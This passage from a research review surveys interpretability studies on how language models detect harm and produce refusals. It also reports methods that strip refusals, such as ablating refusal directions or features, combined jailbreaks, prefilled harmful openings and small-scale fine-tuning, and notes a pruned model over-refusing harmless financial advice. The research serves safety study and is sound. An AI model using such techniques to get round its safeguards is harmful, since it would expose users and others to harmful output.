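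Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, saw something similar within one model, the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of more interpretable features. They switched off the 250 features most associated with harmful requests at layer 9, 20 or 31, and another model scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 5. Compliance rose by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. At layer 31 the style of the answers also changed, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". They take this as a sign that late layers hold the language of refusal.

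The experiment covered only three layers, so the effect could begin anywhere between layers 9 and 20. It used at most 20 prompts in each category, and the 95% confidence interval for the change at layer 20 runs from 0.30 to 1.50.

In their steering tests, adding a vector at layer 25, 28 or 31 made the output break down at lower strengths than adding it at layer 20. This is a problem for the wider evidence, because researchers who pick the layer where steering works best will tend to pick one near the middle, even if refusal doesn't come from there.

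### One direction or many

Researchers also disagree about whether refusal has a single direction. Khindkar and Povarova report that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as whole cones of directions. Any mixture of the directions in a cone with positive weights also controls refusal. Other researchers distinguish the refusal direction from a harmfulness direction.

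In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models. These included refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information, and tasks that the model can't do. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The main difference was in how the refusals were worded. For example, one direction made a model emphasise that it wasn't human, and another that the request was illegal.

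This dispute matters for location because a layer may be important even if the model still refuses after one refusal direction is removed there. Other directions may be carrying the refusal through that layer. Joad and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction for any single kind of refusal turned at most 14.1% of refusals into non-refusals, while removing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. In Llama-3-8B, removing the best single-kind direction turned 39.1%, and removing the mixed one turned 69.5%.

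Joad and colleagues took the directions for each test from one layer and one token position, so the variety they found doesn't show that refusal happens in several places. They also note that information about harm may exist at earlier layers and tokens, which their method would miss. The best layer also depended on the operation. In Llama-3-8B, they steered at layer 16, but removal worked best with a direction from layer 12. Both layers are near the middle of the network, but they are four layers apart.

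Different kinds of refusal may come from different depths. Khindkar and Povarova also switched off features associated with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?". That raised compliance with such questions by 0.35 at layer 9, where the features for harmful requests had almost no effect. At layer 20 the increase was 0.20 and its confidence interval included zero, so the evidence is weak. If the result holds up, a single band for all refusals is unlikely.

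### Checking the methods that pick out safety weights

Many studies of this kind score the parts of a network for importance and report where the highest scores fall. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested whether such scores can be trusted. They used several methods to score individual rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one number in the matrix's output. They then set the chosen rows to zero and measured the change in behaviour.

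For refusal, they looked for rows that push a model towards complying, and do so more strongly on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones. Zeroing those rows should make the model refuse, and with the better scoring methods it did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on hate-related requests rose from 48.8% to more than 80%, and it refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. But the edits also lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points in the hate and crime tests, and raised refusals of harmless requests on a harder benchmark from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

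Eswar and colleagues then ran a control that most localisation studies lack. For each type of request, they zeroed the same number of rows in each layer but chose the rows at random.

| Type of harmful request | Refusals with chosen rows zeroed | Refusals with random rows in the same layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
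| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Changing the right layers was not enough, because the effect also depended on which rows within them changed. A list of layers therefore leaves out most of what determines the effect.

The audit also casts doubt on whether there is one right set of layers. Its two main scoring methods were layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for an output back through the network layer by layer, and integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity along a path of inputs. Both found rows that made models refuse, but they shared only 3–6% of their top-ranked rows, compared with about 0.5% for a random choice. On Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients favoured early layers and relevance propagation late ones. If both sets of rows work, which layers appear important depends partly on the scoring method. Published estimates of how much of a network is enough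 to control refusal also vary widely. Eswar and colleagues cite one study that restored most safety behaviour through about 5% of neurons and another that needed only one neuron.

The audit gives only modest support for the importance of MLP weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, two of the three MLP matrices in each layer contained 77.6% of the rows that relevance propagation ranked highest, but those two matrices contain two-thirds of all the rows.

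A scoring method can also give consistent results and still be wrong. When the researchers scored rows by their average activation, 8 samples of text gave almost the same ranking as 128, with a correlation of 0.994. Yet zeroing the rows this method chose made Llama-3.1-8B refuse less, and its refusals of hate-related requests fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. Zong and colleagues changed weights and observed the behaviour, which is better than relying on scores. But their finding that layers 8–11 ranked first six times would be more convincing if they had also compared each block with an equal number of weights copied at random from across the network.

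Eswar and colleagues ran their layer-matched control on only one model and with one scoring method. Their edits also silence rows that favour compliance, which may not be the rows that normally produce refusals. They tested whether a set of rows was enough to make a model refuse, not whether the model needed those rows to refuse, and the transplants have the same limitation. Putting the counterpart's layers 8–11 into the safety-trained model would help to test whether those layers are needed. If the model stopped refusing, and a similar swap elsewhere in the network made little difference, the case for a narrow band would be much stronger.

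## The view that models judge harm separately from deciding to refuse

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to judge that the request is harmful and then act on that judgment. Studies that look for refusal in particular layers often treat this as one process. Other researchers think there are two, and that a model can help with a request it judges harmful or refuse one it judges harmless. If so, the question of depth needs a separate answer for each process. The judgment of harm could come from pretraining and run through most of the model's layers, while safety training adds little more than a link from that judgment to refusal. The evidence that the two processes are separate is fairly strong in small open models, but how the link works is much less clear.

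### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that deleting the template tokens that follow a harmful request made chat models refuse much less often. This suggests that something important for refusal happens at those tokens. To find out what, they compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

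They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and plain requests without jailbreaks. At each layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal go together in both groups, so separating them requires cases where the model made a mistake. A harmful request that the model answered should lie near the refused harmful requests if activations reflect harm, and near the answered harmless ones if they reflect the decision to refuse.

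Zhao and colleagues examined two kinds of mistake: harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the request, the mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, and at the last token of the template, by whether the model refused. Among these and the neighbouring tokens, the last request token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model.

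They point out a problem with this evidence. The last template token might also reflect harm, and the model might have misjudged these requests by that point. If it mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would answer, and its activations would cluster with those of the harmless group, as they found. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the last request token. The refusal direction comes from the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.1, so they are close to perpendicular. But adding either one makes the models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't show that the two directions do different things.

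### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" after each request and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmful request is then "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, and for a harmless one it is "No", which sounds like a refusal. A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while one that only produces refusal words should push it towards "No".

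Zhao and colleagues ran the test both ways, with these typical results:

| Request | Answer without steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's stated judgment in both rows. The refusal direction doesn't change the judgment of the harmless request, but this is weak evidence, since the answer was already "No" and a push towards refusal words would keep it there. The harmful request is more informative, because adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", so the model described a harmful request as harmless. A direction that represented harm would push the model towards calling the request harmful. The result also shows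 that the refusal direction can override what the model says about harm, even if it doesn't represent harm.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter called jamies objected to the word "refusal", because answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. If the refusal direction mostly produced "No" here, jamies argued, it had not produced a refusal, and perhaps it doesn't control refusal at all. Zhao replied that the name describes what the direction does in ordinary use, and that the direction may work in a shallower way, by bringing out words that mean refusal in a given context. Zhao added that without the instruction to choose between two words, the steered model may ignore the question and decline, or it may still say something like "No".

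The objection is compatible with the two directions being separate, which requires only that they have different effects. But it weakens the idea that the refusal direction is a decision to decline. On Zhao's account, this direction could be closer to a tendency to say "No" and "Sorry", which would fit the view that safety training mainly changes an answer's opening words.

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. The similarity between the two directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) compared them throughout Llama-3.1-8B and found them most similar around layer 12 of 32 and least similar in the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could easily mistake them for one direction.

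Zhao and colleagues call a request's position between the clusters the model's "belief" about harm, which is a convenient label for a distance. The separation between the harm and refusal signals matters for safety because some jailbreaks appear to lower the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high.

### What base models already recognise

If models learn to recognize harm during pretraining, base models should recognize it too. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two deliberately simple classifiers to distinguish malicious requests from normal ones, using activations at the last token in base and chat models from five families. Before the first layer, the classifiers did no better than guessing. Accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% a few layers later. It was about as high in the base models as in the chat models.

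The chat models differed from the base models in the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that layers 16 to 24 produced positive words for normal requests and negative or apologetic ones for malicious requests. The final layers turned these into the usual openings of a response. In the base model, the middle layers produced the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of request. They conclude that alignment connects an early recognition of harm to a response that forms in the middle layers. Across seven chat models, more consistent words in these layers correlated with lower attack success rates (−0.52 for plain malicious requests and −0.81 for jailbreaks). That's a small sample, and models with more safety training could easily score better on both measures.

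A bigger weakness of the classifier result is that the malicious requests came from existing benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the two sets could differ in style as well as harm. The jump after one layer also looks suspicious. Before the first layer, the last position holds only its own token, and a single round of attention can bring in words from the rest of the request, whether or not the network has learned what they mean.

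In 2026, Maruyama and Pace measured harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model, for seven categories of harm such as fraud, violence and invasion of privacy. On ordinary test data, the directions separated harmful from harmless requests very well even before any training. Maruyama and Pace then used test sets in which the harmless prompts were edited copies of harmful ones with the same structure. On these, the untrained network scored close to chance, and the score rose during pretraining. So pretraining does seem to teach a model about harm, but a high score on ordinary data isn't evidence that it has.

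They also found that the directions moved gradually within each stage of training and abruptly between stages. The largest shift came at supervised fine-tuning (the imitation stage), and later preference and reward training mostly left the new directions in place. The directions for every category of harm moved in nearly the same way, which suggests that fine-tuning rearranged the model's activations in general rather than teaching it about each kind of harm separately.

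When Maruyama and Pace added these directions to the finished chat model, the ones from early pretraining either broke its output or had no reliable effect. Directions from later in pretraining raised refusals modestly, and directions from any stage of post-training raised them a lot. This may be because a direction works best when activations are arranged in the same way as in the model it came from, and fine-tuning had rearranged them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that post-training taught the model to recognise harm properly.

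Subtracting the directions had much less effect than adding them. It only modestly lowered the chat model's refusal rate, which was normally about 31% on a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. A strong harm signal can apparently trigger refusal, but weakening the signal doesn't prevent it, so refusal must have other inputs.

### What post-training builds

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar rearrangement in the same model. The study tracked what it calls the moral subspace, a three-dimensional set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. The subspace had almost reached its final form by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training left it there.

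The refusal direction changed far more. Reblitz-Richardson used the same contrast between requests to compute the closest equivalent in the base model, and its cosine similarity to the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. For two unrelated directions, the similarity would be about 0.01, or at most about 0.07 on a stricter comparison that allows for how activations are spread out. The base model therefore has a weak precursor, which fits the finding that base models sometimes refuse. But this precursor stabilized during the last stage of pretraining without getting any closer to the chat model's refusal direction, so most of that direction must come from post-training.

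Removing the refusal direction from the chat version of OLMo 3 reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero, while its performance on moral judgments stayed about the same. This also supports the view that models judge harm separately from deciding to refuse.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information refusals depend on by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. In OLMo 3, refusal responded to a narrow harm signal, not to the broader moral content that the model used when asked for a moral judgment. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Refusals in Llama-3.1-8B did draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. The main causal test covered only OLMo 3, so it isn't safe to say what refusals depend on in general.

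The widest comparison of base and chat models comes from Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They studied 18 pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They scored how far the residual stream $h$ favours refusal at any point by converting it to token scores $z$, as the logit lens does, and comparing a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ with a set of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$:

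$$\text{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Weng and colleagues measured how much each attention or MLP part "writes" towards refusal by how much this score changes when the part adds to the stream. They averaged the change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so a part that pushes towards refusal equally on both kinds of prompt scores zero.

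Post-training did not systematically make harm easier to read from either the attention or the MLP parts. But the total refusal writing by MLPs rose in all 18 pairs, and it became more focused:

| Typical value | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the MLPs' positive refusal writing in the last quarter of the layers | 23.0% | 63.9% |
| MLP writing against refusal, as a ratio of writing towards it | 0.78 | 0.32 |
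| MLP writing towards refusal words, relative to matched sets of other words | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| The same comparison for attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

The last two rows show that the MLPs' writing towards refusal words grew about four times as large as their writing towards comparable words, so training did not simply make their additions larger in every direction.

Weng and colleagues also changed the attention parts lower in the network, which shifted the final refusal score. Resetting the later MLP parts to their normal values removed much of this shift, while resetting the later attention parts removed substantially less. So information about harm seems to reach the refusal words partly through the late MLPs.

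Like the logit lens, the score detects refusal only once it takes the form of words, so the concentration in the last quarter is partly a product of the measure. The comparison between base and chat models is more reliable because it applies the same measure to both. Most of the comparisons used different prompt formats for the two, but the increase in MLP writing persisted in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues retested on identical input.

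### Routing, and policies other than refusing harm

Researchers use the term "routing" for the step from recognising something in a request to choosing how to respond. If developers add routing in post-training, different developers should be able to train their models to recognise the same thing but respond differently. Harmful requests are a poor test of this because nearly all developers want the same response to them.

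Political censorship is a better case to study, as Frank (2026) realised in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. Frank asked open models, many of them Chinese, about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, and trained probes to tell these questions from matched questions on other subjects. The probes were 100% accurate in all nine models, but so were probes that told food from technology, and in one model so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a probe can separate almost anything. The meaningful test was to train the probes on all but one of the political subjects and test them on the one left out. On this kind of test, probes trained on the real labels stayed above chance, while those trained on random labels did not.

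Human reviewers read the answers that four of the models gave in Chinese:

| Model | Probe accuracy on a subject left out of training | Common types of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% propaganda, 3% accurate |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% propaganda, 41% evasive |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 88% accurate, 12% refusals |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 59% evasive, 34% accurate |

(An answer could count as more than one type.) Political sensitivity was readable in all four models, yet they behaved very differently, so its readability is a poor guide to what a model will do. Frank then removed the direction for political sensitivity from four models, three of them in the table. Three of the four began to give accurate answers, which means the facts were already stored in them. The fourth often made up events, apparently because its factual knowledge was entangled with the direction.

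These experiments extend the separation between judging and refusing from harm to political censorship, but they don't show that censorship and safety share a mechanism. In models from three developers, the directions for the two were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05. In a fourth developer's model, they were nearly the same in the early layers, with a similarity of 0.93.

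Routing can also select responses other than refusal. In one model family, refusals of the political questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while the answers became more slanted towards the Chinese government's position. Someone counting only refusals would have concluded that censorship had disappeared. The slant scores are rough, because they came from a single AI judge.

### Gate heads and amplifier heads

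A month later, Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, tried to find the parts of the model that do the routing. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads across its layers, each of which copies information forward from certain earlier tokens. Frank narrowed these down in stages, using 120 pairs of prompts that each matched a politically sensitive prompt with an ordinary one.

Head 17 in layer 17 came 292nd when heads were ranked by their direct contribution to refusal words in the output. The next test weakened each candidate head's signal for political sensitivity and measured how much more likely the model became to continue as it would for the ordinary prompt. The same head came sixth on the smaller set of 24 pairs that Frank used to choose candidates.

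Frank then ran an interchange test on the top ten heads, replacing a head's output on one prompt with its output on the matched prompt. Putting the output from the ordinary prompt into the sensitive run shows whether the head is needed, and putting the output from the sensitive prompt into the ordinary run shows whether the head can start the process by itself. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked first on the two tests combined. It attended mainly to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on ordinary ones.

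Frank calls it a gate because it seems to start a process that later heads carry on. When Frank switched it off, five of six later heads contributed less to refusal. Frank calls these later heads amplifiers. They are mostly in layers 22 and 23 and attend mainly to formatting and position. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B have a similar arrangement, and both have the gate in layer 13.

The Qwen head's effect is much too small to call it a "gate", which suggests a switch that everything has to pass through. Swapping the head's output closed 1.13% of the gap between sensitive and ordinary prompts in one direction and 0.34% in the other, though even this is far more than chance would produce. The interchange test covered only ten heads, so a better candidate may exist.

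The effect on actual answers was smaller still. Human raters read Phi-4-mini's answers to 33 harmful requests, all of which the unmodified model refused. The model still refused 32 with the gate switched off, but only 8 with ten heads across several layers switched off. In Gemma, a similar intervention on groups of heads stopped only one of 30 refusals. Frank accepts that the gate is not a self-contained switch. An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* reported the same pattern in twelve models, but the current version claims the full set of evidence for only three and treats the other nine as candidates. The experiments support the claim that routing involves many heads, some of which start the process while others strengthen it.

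### Detection heads and refusal heads

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, addressed the same question by identifying two kinds of attention head, detection heads and refusal heads. To find detection heads, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and picked the heads whose attention moves most towards that word when it is harmful. These heads lie mainly in the early and middle layers. Refusal heads are the ones whose output points most strongly along a refusal direction while the model writes its answer. Chu and colleagues used the same direction to pick out individual MLP neurons, which they call safety neurons.

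If the detection heads feed the refusal heads, swapping only the detection heads' output between two paired prompts should change how strongly the refusal heads respond. It did in most of the six models. The figures are the share of the normal difference between harmful and neutral prompts that the swap accounted for:

| Model | Neutral output put into the harmful run | Harmful output put into the neutral run |
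|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.7% | 18.2% |

These shares are much larger than Frank's, mainly because Chu and colleagues swapped a whole group of heads and measured the effect on other heads, while Frank swapped one head and measured its effect on the model's predicted text. A signal of harm from the detection heads did more to start a refusal response than its absence did to stop one. Maruyama and Pace found the same asymmetry when they added and subtracted harmfulness directions, which suggests that models have other ways of detecting harm.

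Llama 3 barely fits this account. Chu and colleagues suggest that its path from detection to refusal is more spread out, or partly bypasses these heads. Their method for finding detection heads also relies on a single telltale word, so it would miss heads that respond to requests whose harm comes from the overall context. In all six models, removing safety neurons weakened the refusal heads more than removing detection heads did, so the MLPs seem to carry much of the signal between the detection heads and the refusal heads.

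### One harm signal in six languages

Models often refuse a request in English but comply with it in a language with less training data. The model may fail to detect the harm in the other language, or it may detect the harm and still not refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested which explanation holds in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and the main Indian languages.

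At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for the different languages were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those and English. The signal was strongest in English but clearly present in every language. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 in the last layer.

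Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its layers contain many alternative MLPs, or experts, and send each token through only a few. Kompella and Mahajan compared the ten experts most associated with harm in each language. These sets overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but barely overlapped by the last layer. The model seems to recognize harm with many of the same experts across languages but to turn that recognition into a refusal with different ones, which would explain why refusal can fail in one language alone.

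When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction once at layer 10, refusal words became more likely in the next few layers, but the effect was gone by the output. When they added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless requests. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful ones. Adding the harmfulness direction had a strong effect at layers 5 to 10 and a much weaker one from layer 12 on, so the model may commit to refusing or complying at about that point.

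Part of this conflicts with Zhao's results. Zhao and colleagues could cause refusals by adding either direction, but in Sarvam-30B the refusal direction caused at most one refusal in five attempts. This could be because Kompella and Mahajan took their direction from a different point, where the model gives its verdict, or because Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan repeated some of the work on Qwen3-30B-A3B and again found that late layers write the refusal. But that model doesn't reason first, so the finding that refusal builds up as the model writes comes only from Sarvam-30B.

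### Refusing because the answer is unknown

Models also decline questions they can't answer, such as a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist. If models judge harm separately from deciding to refuse, these refusals might share a refusal step with safety refusals without involving a judgment of harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tested this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one question the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each.

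For both kinds of refusal, the researchers computed the average difference in activations between the refused and answerable versions. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, which was between a quarter and half of the way up the network. The part specific to each kind of refusal became prominent only in the last few layers. There the logit lens decoded it into words such as "presently" for missing knowledge and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety, while the shared part gave "sorry" and "regret". The paper describes this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the reason later.

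That order is the opposite of what we would expect if the model first identified a reason and then refused because of it. But the model must have some information about the reason earlier, or it would have no basis for refusing. The late signal is more likely to be the wording of the explanation than the reason itself. When the researchers added the part specific to each kind of refusal, the explanation shifted towards uncertainty in one case and safety in the other. All six models were chat models, three of them with extra training on both kinds of refusal, so the results don't show whether the shared part comes from pretraining.

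### Where the studies place each step

Most of these studies find that harm is readable first and the words of refusal appear late, but they agree much less about which layers are involved. In the table, 0% is a model's first layer and 100% is its last. The figures are approximate.

| Study and model | Harm or sensitivity readable | Refusal begins | Refusal strengthened or put into words |
|---|---|---|---|
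| Zhou and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Within the first 15% | 50–75% | Final layers |
| Frank, Qwen3-8B | 43–46% | 49% | 63–66% |
| Kompella and Mahajan, Sarvam-30B | 50–61% | 61–67% | 83–100% |
| Weng and colleagues, 18 pairs of models | Mainly early layers | Not measured | 75–100% |
| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis*, six models | Not measured | 25–50% | Final layers |

Some of the disagreement comes from the measurement methods. A classifier can detect harm in the first layers from a few telling words, long before the model has a signal that works across subjects or languages. The early figure for the shared refusal direction comes from cosine similarity, which ignores the length of vectors, so the direction could be settled by the middle of the network and still be weak there, as the growth of the refusal signal in Sarvam-30B suggests. Layers 8–11, the block that did best in the weight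 transplants, also lie between a quarter and half of the way up the network, but nobody has tested whether the weights in that block produce the shared refusal direction.

The studies also differ on which parts of a layer produce the refusal signal. Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write most of it, and that in Sarvam-30B the attention part of the last layer worked against refusal. Halving that part's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, Frank attributed only about 23% of the direct push towards refusal to MLPs. The choice of prompts may explain some of this difference. Frank used political prompts, and Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120, so most of that measurement comes from prompts the model answered.

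## The view that alignment training also changes how harmful text is generated

When someone gets a model past its refusal, the model still has to write the harmful answer. Researchers disagree about how safety training affects its ability to do so. Some think training only makes the model less likely to use this ability. Others think training rearranges the weights the ability depends on without removing it.

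### The case for suppression

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue that safety training makes a model's existing refusal behaviour more likely and harmful text less likely, but doesn't remove the ability to write harmful text. They take this idea from research on reasoning, where reinforcement learning seemed to change how often models used their existing skills rather than give them new ones. They didn't directly test whether the same is true of safety training.

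Instead they combined several known jailbreak techniques against gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and the attack success rate rose from 14.3% to 71.4%. The experiment is small: these rates represent one and five of the seven categories of harm they tested, with ten prompts in each. A successful jailbreak shows only that the model can still write harmful text, which people who think training rearranges the ability also accept.

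Studies of the models' internals provide better evidence. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined a model before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs. The training stopped the model from writing toxic text but did not remove its ability to write it. The model had learned an "offset", spread over its layers, that bypassed the parts that produce toxicity, and the researchers could easily reactivate those parts. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the dampening of a few neurons could not fully explain the drop in toxicity.

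A statement of harmful intent can also stop a model from using knowledge it still has. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features for harm and refusal combined to reduce the model's attention to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, so the model clearly still had the knowledge. Goel and colleagues present this work as preliminary, and picking a letter is much simpler than writing a harmful answer.

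### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

None of this shows whether the ability works the same way as before training. To study this question, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that a model needs for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones, set them to zero, and checked which abilities got worse. Their main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

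They began by removing each model's refusals and having it answer 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. They then gave every weight $W$ a score, averaged over these answers:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W)$. If a weight is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.5, its score is −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less probable. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to the probability of harmful answers.

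Many of these weights could also be important for writing in general, so Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign, and spared any that ranked high. They pruned the rest, which made up between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1. Only specific, relevant answers score high, so a model that agrees to help and then writes nonsense scores low. On AdvBench requests where the answer's harmful opening was already supplied, pruning reduced Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04 and Qwen-14B's from 0.17 to 0. The pruned models mostly went back to refusing, even partway into an answer.

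A return to refusal could mean that pruning had strengthened refusal and left the harmful ability intact. So Orgad and colleagues also removed the weights that support refusal and supplied a harmful opening. The pruned models then often produced incoherent or endlessly repeated text. In this harder test on AdvBench, pruning could reduce harmfulness by 82% to 95% in the three models while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points.

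The effect was weaker on HEx-PHI, where two of the three models kept a good deal of their harmful ability. Under the same combined attack, pruning reduced Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. Pruned Qwen-14B scored 0.13, but pruned Qwen-32B scored 0.46. The effect was probably weaker partly because Orgad and colleagues used AdvBench to choose both the weights and the amount of pruning.

### Side effects and controls

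Pruning reduced most ordinary abilities only slightly. Accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen-14B, and the largest losses were in following instructions. But pruning also had a serious side effect that standard benchmarks did not show. When Orgad and colleagues asked for harmless financial advice, the share of questions that Llama refused rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, although Qwen-14B apologised first 73% of the time. Some of the pruned weights apparently suppress refusal.

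Orgad and colleagues included the kind of control that Eswar and colleagues found missing from most attempts to locate refusal. Pruning random weights of similar size, with the same number in each matrix, had almost no effect on harmful answers or anything else. Pruning the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harm, but by less. Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to factual knowledge, to check that it wouldn't find a separable set of weights for any ability they chose. Removing the weights behind factual answers damaged harmful answers roughly in proportion to factual ones, so the method doesn't separate every ability equally well.

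To test whether different kinds of harm share weights, they pruned weights chosen using only one kind, such as malware, and tested the model on another. They first removed requests that belonged to both kinds, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Pruning the malware weights substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and almost every pair they tried showed the same effect. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably, but hardly overlapped at all with the set for trivia.

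This makes it unlikely that a model has a separate mechanism for each kind of harm. But the effect on financial advice suggests that the shared weights may be tied to whatever the model has learned to refuse, and to related harmless subjects, rather than to harm as such.

The pruned models could still recognise harm. Given a neutral opening to prevent refusals, Llama still identified essentially all harmful requests, and the score for its explanations of why they were harmful fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5. But it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. Qwen-14B's explanation score fell from 5.0 to 3.9. The ability to judge harm is therefore largely separate from the ability to write harmful text, although pruning weakened it somewhat.

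Much of the knowledge also survived the pruning, since training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the right format but little useful content. This result is closer to the suppression view than the paper's main conclusion might suggest. Orgad and colleagues write that safety training builds "a refusal gate without modifying the underlying capabilities". Their claim about reorganisation is about which weights the model depends on when it uses those capabilities.

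### Comparing models before and after alignment

If alignment causes the reorganisation, it should be harder to remove harmful answers from a base model without damaging other abilities. Orgad and colleagues tried different amounts of pruning on base and chat models and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness that cost no more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. All these figures come from AdvBench requests with a harmful opening supplied:

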